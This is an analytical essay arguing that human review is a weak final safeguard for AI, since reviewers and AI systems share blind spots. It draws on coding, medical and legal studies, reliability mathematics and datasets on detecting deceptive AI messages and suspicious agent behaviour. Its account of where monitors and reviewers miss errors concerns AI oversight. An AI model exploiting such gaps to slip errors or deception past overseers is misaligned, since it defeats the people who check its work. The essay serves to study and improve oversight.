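# Shared blind spots and the argument against human review as the final safeguard for advanced AI

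## The argument and what it is aimed at

Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output or intended action and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Many laws, company procedures and plans for controlling advanced AI end with such a check. One argument against relying on it is that it fails where people need it most, because the mistakes an AI system still makes are largely ones that reviewers do not notice. Bainbridge (1983) had already raised this worry about automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. If a computer takes over decisions because human judgement is not good enough for them, Bainbridge concluded, a person told to monitor those decisions faces "an impossible task".

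One example is a programmer approving code written by an AI agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, put 36 programmers in that position. In one task, the agent had to write a function that turns a member's charges into a running total, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The automatic checks covered only basic functionality, so the code passed and no warning appeared on the screen. The programmer could read the code, run examples, question the agent, and then either fix the function or hand it over.

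That decision is human review. It is a *final safeguard* if no later check follows it, so that whatever the programmer hands over goes into use. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's actual errors that the reviewer catches. Across the whole study, the programmers faced hidden defects of this kind 71 times and fixed 28 of them, a catch rate of 39%. Accuracy can be high even when the catch rate is low. If a system errs once in a hundred outputs, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no errors.

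A *shared blind spot* is a class of cases in which the AI makes errors that the reviewer misses. An average catch rate can hide one. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed the refund bug in 75% of attempts but the defect in a task called Conflicts in only 8%. The researchers planted these defects, so the experiment shows which errors reviewers overlook but not which ones an AI tends to make unprompted.

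### The argument in steps

1. Human review is the last check: what the reviewer lets through takes effect.
2. The value of a last check lies in the errors it catches.
3. The errors still present when the AI's work reaches the reviewer cluster in cases that reviewers judge badly.
4. So the check is weakest where the harm is greatest.

Whether review comes last is a factual question about each deployment, and it is usually easy to settle by looking at the procedure. The claim about value concerns what a safeguard is for, so it is not empirical, and someone who wants human review for other reasons can reject it. The clustering claim is empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. It may hold in one workplace and fail in the next. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), which is about doctors working with language models, treats the overlap between the doctors'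 errors and the model's as something each hospital has to measure for its own task, mix of cases, model version and workflow.

The word "still" in the third step connects the argument to *advanced* AI. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, 90 plain and 10 subtle, and a reviewer catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer stops 82 errors. A better version of the system then avoids 80 of the plain errors. The reviewer, who is exactly as good as before, stops 10 of the remaining 20, so the catch rate drops from 82% to 50%. Fewer errors get through (10 instead of 18), but nine of them are subtle, the same number as before.

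The fourth step, the conclusion about harm, is close to a tautology if it means only that damage comes from the errors reviewers miss, since an error they catch does no damage. People who press the argument usually make the stronger claim that reviewers also judge badly in the cases where a mistake would be worst. This is an empirical claim and could be false, since a lethal drug dose, for example, may be very easy to spot. On the other side, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect reviewers to find flaws harder to catch in high-level research decisions than in narrow operational tasks, though they offer this as a possibility and not as a measurement.

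A blind spot can come to be shared in three ways. In *common difficulty*, the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI. In a study that Amoei and colleagues cite, breast lesions that radiologists struggle to diagnose on a mammogram are also difficult for AI. In *influence*, seeing the AI's answer leads the reviewer into the AI's mistake. Physicians in a randomised trial lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. In *selection*, training or filtering by human approval removes only the errors people notice, as when raters mark down a chatbot's clumsy falsehoods but let its smooth ones pass. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of such a feedback loop between weak oversight and training, and the UK AI Security Institute has raised a related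 concern about handing AI safety research to AI.

The routes are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. This is a sensible defence against influence, but it doesn't help with a lesion that neither the doctor nor the model can detect.

### Making a mistake and missing one

A reviewer has to notice mistakes in an AI's work. A person can be good at this but bad at avoiding the same mistakes when doing the task, or the reverse. One way to test for shared blind spots is to give people and an AI the same problems and count how often both get them wrong, but this only measures whether people make the AI's mistakes when they do the task themselves.

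Invented legal citations show that human review can fail even when humans and AI make different kinds of errors. A lawyer working from a law library may misread a case but will hardly ever invent one by accident, complete with a name and a court. Yet *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes an appeal in which non-existent cases had got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them until the appeal court vacated it. Fabricated references have also got past peer reviewers at leading conferences. The lawyer, the court and the peer reviewers would not have made these errors themselves, but they did not look for them, or the errors looked like the genuine citations around them.

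People may also be able to see that a function is wrong even if they could not have written it. A programmer can expose the refund bug without writing any billing code, by entering an approved charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance comes to zero. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an article about policing, argues that a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis or deriving it independently. This is too strong as a claim about all work. It is more convincing for the work the article discusses, such as summaries and narrative assessments of evidence, where no quick test exists and checking properly can mean reading all the sources again.

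People may miss a defect even when a test produces the evidence needed to find it. In the programming study, participants produced evidence capable of revealing the hidden defect in 35 of the 71 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not recognize what it meant. Participants were also usually confident in solutions that still contained a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect went unfixed, they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

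Amoei and colleagues build this distinction into the audit they propose for hospitals. Evaluators first score clinicians and the model separately on the same cases, which shows how many of the other's errors each *could* correct. They then repeat the test with clinicians using the model, because only this shows what happens when one sees the other's answer.

### Complaints that better conditions could cure

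Most criticism of human review concerns problems other than shared blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also describe agents that generate more material than anyone can read, interfaces that hide what matters, and skills that decay through lack of use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises, found that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on output that was fine.

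These problems are serious and may well account for most of the errors that get through review today. But an employer could in principle fix them with more staff, shorter shifts, better pay and a real power to refuse. The argument about shared blind spots concerns the errors that a rested, competent reviewer with enough time and full authority would still approve.

In practice the distinction is not sharp. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not, which suggests that some of the misses were due to a lack of effort. Expertise also helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The second figure is rough because there were only seven advanced programmers, but by that estimate even they left more than four in ten defects unfixed. An organisation can hire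 experts where they exist, but not for work that is beyond any person's ability to judge.

### Who relies on human review

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people increasingly regard human oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard" against AI risks. They add that how well it detects errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, which is the point at issue. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. Businesses also rely on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems across 26 domains, in which 74% of the systems rely primarily on human evaluation.

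The companies that build the most capable systems use people more sparingly, as a check after automated monitors. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and staff read about 50. They call the human reviewers the last line of defence against what the monitors miss, but found no published test of how well those reviewers perform. They propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many escape both the monitors and the people. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Such a test would measure the catch rate directly but would probably overestimate it, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently and testers can only plant flaws they can think of.

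The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements have been applied, which comes close to describing a final safeguard. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

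Article 14 also addresses influence, one of the three routes, by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It has no specific provision for cases that are hard for both person and machine, and it does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Article 14 is not yet binding, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I.

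Ben Green had examined the assumption behind rules of this kind some years earlier. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds two flaws in them. The first is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The second is that, as a result, the policies legitimize faulty algorithms, giving a false sense of security while agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit that case to democratic review.

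Green's first criticism is broader than the argument about shared blind spots because it covers every reason people oversee badly, including those that could be fixed. It also does not imply that human review is worthless. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations the system made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with human review removing many errors while still missing far too many to be the final safeguard.

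### What the argument leaves untouched

Correcting errors is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for a human in the loop. A person may also be there to give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, bear liability, or slow things down. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser likewise separate whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate from whether it serves legitimacy and dignity. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a human being to answer for it, regardless of how often the official catches errors.

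Accountability can still be misplaced when the person held responsible had no means of seeing the error. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the company at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. The argument about blind spots does not refute the case for having someone answerable, but that case alone does not show that it should be the person nearest the output.

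A catch rate presupposes *ground truth*, a correct answer established independently of both the AI and the reviewer. Questions of value, such as whether a rule for allocating housing treats two families fairly, differ from a refund bug in this respect. Considered human judgement helps to settle the right answer, so there is no independent list of errors that the reviewer could have missed. But such judgements also rest on facts, which the AI may supply. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning through omission, even if every statement in it comes from the source. An official relying on the AI's account may therefore judge fairly between the wrong claims.

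## The mathematics of two checkers that fail on the same cases

Suppose an AI system errs in 4% of its outputs and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. The share of outputs that are wrong and still get through is 0.4%, the product of the two figures, only if errors are, on average, no harder to notice where the AI tends to make them than elsewhere. Engineers met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs. Their mathematics also applies to a person checking a machine.

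### The covariance formula

Let *a* be the probability that the AI errs on a given kind of case, and *m* the probability that the reviewer misses an error there. Both vary from one kind of case to another. Averaged over cases in the proportions in which they turn up:

**share of outputs wrong and missed = (average of *a*) × (average of *m*) + covariance of *a* and *m***

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the average, over all cases, of *a*'s deviation from its mean multiplied by *m*'s deviation from its mean. If the AI and the reviewer tend to find the same cases difficult, the covariance is positive and more errors get through than multiplying the two averages would suggest. If the reviewer does best on the cases the AI finds hardest, the covariance is negative and fewer errors get through.

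Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a formula for the probability that two programs written by different people to the same specification both fail. In their model, the difficulty of an input is the proportion of a population of programmers who would write a program that fails on it. If two programmers are drawn at random and never communicate, their programs fail independently on any given input. On an input drawn at random, however, the probability that both programs fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, multiplying the failure rates never overestimates the probability of joint failure, and it is exact only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

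One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the size of the effect with a toy case of five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two will fail together, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

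*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalises the model to two programs produced by different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. This version is more relevant here because a person and an AI do not come from one population. The variance becomes a covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative, so a pair can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This benefit depends on the two checkers finding different cases hard, which they may not do even if they differ in many visible ways.

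Negative dependence also occurs in practice. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs where one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so these faults could never make both programs wrong at once. If an AI erred only by granting bad loans and a loan officer only by refusing good ones, the officer would stop every bad loan.

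### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are easy and 100 hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI's error rate | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Chance that the reviewer misses an error | 5% | 70% | 11.5% |
| AI's errors | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Errors missed | 0.45 | 21 | 21.45 |

If the two checkers failed independently, we would expect 1,000 × 3.9% × 11.5%, or about 4.5 missed errors. The true figure is about 21.5, and the covariance between their failures accounts for the whole difference of 17. The reviewer catches 45% of the errors.

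The 11.5% in the last column is an average over all outputs, so it describes errors placed at random. A tester who planted errors that way would find that the reviewer catches 88.5% of them, almost twice the catch rate for the AI's own errors. The planted-flaw tests that Apollo Research proposes for AI companies could overstate the catch rate in the same way unless the testers put the flaws where the AI tends to err.

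A different reviewer might have the same average miss rate of 11.5% but miss 12.5% of errors in easy outputs and only 2.5% in hard ones. Fewer than two of the AI's 39 errors would then get through. A reviewer's average miss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well they would safeguard against a particular AI's errors.

As in the earlier example of plain and subtle errors, a better AI can make the same reviewer look worse while the system becomes safer. If a new version makes a tenth as many errors on easy outputs, total errors fall from 39 to 30.9. The original reviewer misses about 21.0 of the remaining errors, so the catch rate drops from 45% to 32%.

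The gain in safety is small, though, at less than half an error per thousand outputs. If the developers had instead halved the AI's errors on hard outputs, the number missed would have fallen to about 11 and the catch rate would have risen to 54%. Anyone judging whether a system is safe needs to know how many errors get through and how much harm each does, as well as the catch rate.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

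Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies in real programming. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment on the question in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which they were told not to discuss with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

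Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot there were two possibilities. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

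About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They offered hypotheses to explain this but did not test them. One is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another is that compilers and testing remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second is right, routine checks make the remaining errors more alike. The argument against human review depends on this being true of the errors that reach a reviewer.

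Supporters of multi-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. They said that the programmers were students working casually, that the task was too small to allow variety, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson responded almost five years after first publishing their results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than the critics' own, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also noted that the critics' large later study had used students too. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that it left *less* room for variety, and its published papers contained no test of independence.

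The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the one problem they studied.

It is unclear how far the size of the effect generalises, and their task may have exaggerated it. Bishop notes that the specification joins many conditions with "or". A mistake about one condition then affects the result only when all the others are false, so unrelated mistakes in different programs tend to show up on the same inputs. He says this alone could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred.

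Majority voting still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that, across all possible three-program systems drawn from the 27 programs, the average system was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some systems were less reliable than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents as the programmers. They requested 69 programs in three programming languages from models by several companies, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and it recurred across languages and across different companies' agents.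 Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

In both experiments, all the programs did the task and none checked another's work. The results are good evidence that separate workers find the same cases hard, but weaker evidence about reviewers, who may notice a mistake they would have made themselves.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

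Programs that run side by side do not see each other's answers, but a reviewer normally sees the AI's. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled this situation in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Their example is a specialist who reads mammograms with a program that marks suspicious features. They consider only patients who have cancer. The program fails if it does not mark the relevant features, and the specialist fails if they do not recall the patient for more tests.

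The model has two separate failure rates for the reader, one for cases where the machine succeeds and one for cases where it fails:

**reader's failure rate = (failure rate when the machine succeeds) × (chance that it succeeds) + (failure rate when the machine fails) × (chance that it fails)**

What matters most is the difference between the reader's two rates. If it is zero, the reader does equally well whether or not the machine is right. If it is 100 percentage points, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with figures that are invented but of a realistic size:

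| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the machine fails | 18% | 90% |
| Difference between the reader's two rates | 4 points | 50 points |

With these figures, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If engineers made the machine fail a tenth as often on easy cases, that rate would drop only to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on easy cases without a correct mark. The same improvement on difficult cases would lower it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of cases are difficult. With a machine that never failed, the reader would still miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the machine has marked correctly.

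This reader makes up for 82% of the machine's failures on easy cases and 10% on difficult ones. The machine also fails most often on the cases where its failures most impair the reader's performance. This is another positive covariance, between the machine's failure rate and the difference in the last row, and it adds 1.4 percentage points to the share of cancers missed.

A large difference between the reader's two rates does not prove that the machine misleads the reader. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class of "difficult" cases may mix milder ones, where both reader and machine tend to succeed, with severe ones, where both tend to fail. The two rates would then differ widely even if the reader ignored the machine. To separate the machine's influence from shared difficulty, researchers also have to test how people do without the machine. The mammography experiments that grew out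 of this model took up that question.

The reader's two rates may also change when the machine changes. Readers who come to trust a better machine may look less carefully and miss a larger share of its remaining failures. The worked example above leaves this out because it assumes that the reviewer stays the same. Strigini and colleagues expected the effect to be small in breast screening, because cancers are rare and the machine seldom misses one, so readers would hardly notice an improvement. That argument is much weaker in work where people see the AI succeed hundreds of times a day.

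### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation can add others. How much they contribute depends on how far their errors coincide. Take *n* equally reliable judges, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together. The average of their verdicts varies by chance (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times as much as a single verdict does. For independent judges this factor would be 1 divided by their number, so the panel is worth

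***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)**

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.2. However many more join, the total never exceeds 1/*r*, which here is 2.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about experts' numerical estimates.

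Judges can show correlations of this size without conferring. Two reviewers with the miss rates from the worked example, 5% on easy outputs and 70% on hard ones, would have a correlation of 0.37 on errors planted at random, solely because both miss more errors in the hard outputs.

Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, for ten AI judges on a different task, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. People seem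 to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the panel averages its verdicts. Many safeguards instead let any one reviewer stop an output. In the worked example, one reviewer misses 21.5 of the AI's 39 errors. Three such reviewers judging each output separately miss more, 23.6, if it takes a majority to reject an output, because on a hard output two of the three will usually overlook the error. If a single objection is enough, they miss only 10.3, but they also raise more false alarms.

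Even this improvement depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors. A 70% miss rate on hard outputs may mean that any given reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error. It may also mean that everyone can see nine of the 30 errors and nobody can see the other 21. In the second case, a hundred reviewers, each with a veto, would still miss those 21. A single reviewer's miss rate would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires several people to check the same outputs.

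### What only measurement can supply

None of these formulas gives the size or sign of the covariance for a real reviewer and a real AI. Littlewood and Miller's result allows it to be positive or negative. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can rarely estimate the key term for new software, because they would need many separately written versions to learn how often each input causes a failure.

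Human review is easier to study in this respect because many people can check the same outputs. But someone still has to determine whether each output is correct, which includes finding the errors that neither the AI nor any reviewer noticed. Errors may also be scarce, as in the worked example, which has only 39 in 1,000 outputs.

How many errors get through also depends on the mix of cases. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were difficult instead of 100, the covariance would rise by more than three-quarters and the number of missed errors would roughly double, with the same AI and the same reviewer. An overall failure rate from one hospital or company therefore does not apply to another. Failure rates measured separately for easy and difficult cases can apply to both, if the classes are well chosen and people behave the same way in both places. In the example by Strigini and colleagues, a trial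 that deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases than occurs in practice gives a failure rate of 23.5%. Reweighting the two classes to match the mix in practice gives an expected rate of 18.9%.

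## Measurements of how far reviewers' mistakes overlap with the AI's

To measure the overlap, researchers need the AI's answer to each item, the answer of a person who has not seen the AI's, and the correct answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled all three for 3,957 items from eight datasets, the largest known collection for tasks relevant to AI safety. Some items ask whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Others test factual or cultural knowledge, or ask which of two replies a user preferred.

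The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Other raters answered the same items with AI assistance. The researchers mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a second model. Unassisted raters did not see either model's answers, so any overlap between their mistakes and a model's reflects items that both found difficult rather than the model's influence.

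### How often both are wrong

Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| All | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the committees' and Sonnet's errors were independent, both would be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7%, or 13.0%, of the items. They were both wrong on 22.0%, which gives a positive covariance of 9 percentage points. Committees were right on 76% of the items that Sonnet got right but only 37% of those it got wrong. They were right on 36% of the items that Gemini got wrong.

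Pooling easy datasets with hard ones creates some overlap, but this explains less than a fifth of the overlap beyond what would be expected from independent errors. The accuracies that Shi and colleagues publish for each dataset imply that the reviewers and the AI would both be wrong on about 13% of the 3,163 test items if errors were independent *within* each dataset. They were actually both wrong on about 21%.

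The 37% is the study's closest figure to a catch rate, but it measures how well people do the task themselves rather than how well they check Sonnet's work.

### Which errors people got right

The overlap varies a great deal between tasks. The last two columns of this table come from the published accuracies on the test items.

| Task (dataset) | Sonnet right | Committee right | Sonnet's errors | Share of those errors where the committee was right |
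|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS) | 81% | 80% | 45 | 53% |
| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? (SHADE-Arena) | 69% | 61% | 33 | 52% |
| Should the robot do this? (SafeAgentBench) | 78% | 85% | 111 | 46% |
| When should groups be treated differently? (Diff-Aware) | 84% | 38% | 9 | 44% |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 73% | 71% | 334 | 40% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? (Attune) | 53% | 46% | 192 | 36% |
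| Is this message deceptive? (Liar's Bench) | 47% | 47% | 198 | 28% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 49% | 40% | 121 | 22% |

The messages that misled Sonnet mostly misled the committees too. The question about deception has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, but committees were right on only 28%. They were not simply guessing, because they were right on 69% of the messages that Sonnet judged correctly.

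It also matters whether the errors are false alarms or missed deceptions. One part of Liar's Bench consists of reports by an AI share trader that had received insider tips. Sonnet flagged 31 honest reports that the committees cleared. It also caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed, while the committees caught none that Sonnet missed. Human review would have reduced false alarms here without catching any more deception.

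The robot tasks gave the opposite result. When an instruction stated the objects and actions, committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. The committees may have done so well because most people know a good deal about household accidents.

### Whether people and AI find the same things hard

Other studies disagree about how widely people and AI models find the same questions difficult. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared language models with students on 3,202 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected if it had chosen among the wrong options at random.

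Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found similar overlap in everyday reasoning. One of their problems asks whether a bowl of soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Many people and models wrongly answer "warmer", though the soup is not on the stove. Across problem categories, the accuracy of 142 people correlated at 0.89 with the answers of one small model, Gemma 4 12B. Inattention does not explain the mistakes well, since people in a second group tended to repeat theirs when they saw a problem again.

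However, the answers of the more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, tracked human answers less closely. These models were right on 90% and 87% of the problems, compared with 71% for people. If that pattern holds elsewhere, fewer problems will be difficult for both people and AI as AI improves. This would help reviewers only if they could recognise the less familiar errors that remained.

Some similarities between human and AI errors persist in models built for extended reasoning. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer and found them for about half of the human and machine errors they considered. Both people and models often settled on a rule that was too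 simple or fitted only some of the examples. People's partial rules most often fitted the first examples on the screen. A reviewer who checks an AI's rule against only the first example or two could easily approve a mistake of this kind.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), however, reports that in school work, the short answers on which human markers disagree are not necessarily hard for language models. The models have trouble with children's spelling, for example, even where human markers agree. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that models are also poor at predicting what people will find hard. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with actual difficulty, and advanced models agreed more with one another than with the human results. An AI system may therefore be bad at predicting which of its outputs a reviewer will struggle with.

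### Adding people

One reply to the argument is that an organisation can use several reviewers, who will cover one another's gaps. Shi and colleagues publish results for individual raters as well as for committees, which makes a partial test possible. On the test items, an individual was right 59% of the time and a committee of three 65% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement came on items that Sonnet had already got right:

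| | One rater | Committee of three |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when Sonnet was right | 70% | 78% |
| Right, when Sonnet was wrong | 35.5% | 36.6% |

Voting slightly lowered accuracy on the deceptive messages that Sonnet got wrong. Individuals judged 31% of them correctly and committees 28%. A vote corrects a mistake made by one rater, but when most raters are wrong, as in the earlier example of three reviewers, it overrules those who are right.

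These committees had more people but little planned diversity, since all the raters came from the same online pool. Advanced programmers fixed far more hidden defects than beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, so expertise could matter more than the number of reviewers. Shi and colleagues did not compare specialists with lay raters on Sonnet's errors or build panels from different disciplines, so their results do not show whether a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer would together catch what three lay raters missed.

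Forecasting offers further evidence that people differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for effective numbers, a panel of models with that correlation would be worth at most 1.3 independent forecasters, regardless of its size.

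### Adding AI systems

Other AI systems could also catch errors that a person misses, but in the data from Shi and colleagues, a second model, Gemini, was right less often than human committees on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Gemini answered about 24% of those questions correctly and the committees 37%, although their overall accuracy was almost equal. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a human committee. In every dataset, committees also correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong.

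Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this kind of similarity grows as models improve. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers devised a measure that removes this effect, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

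Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each model gives the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. Independent models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits the study of review because a reviewer who reaches a different wrong answer may still notice a problem.

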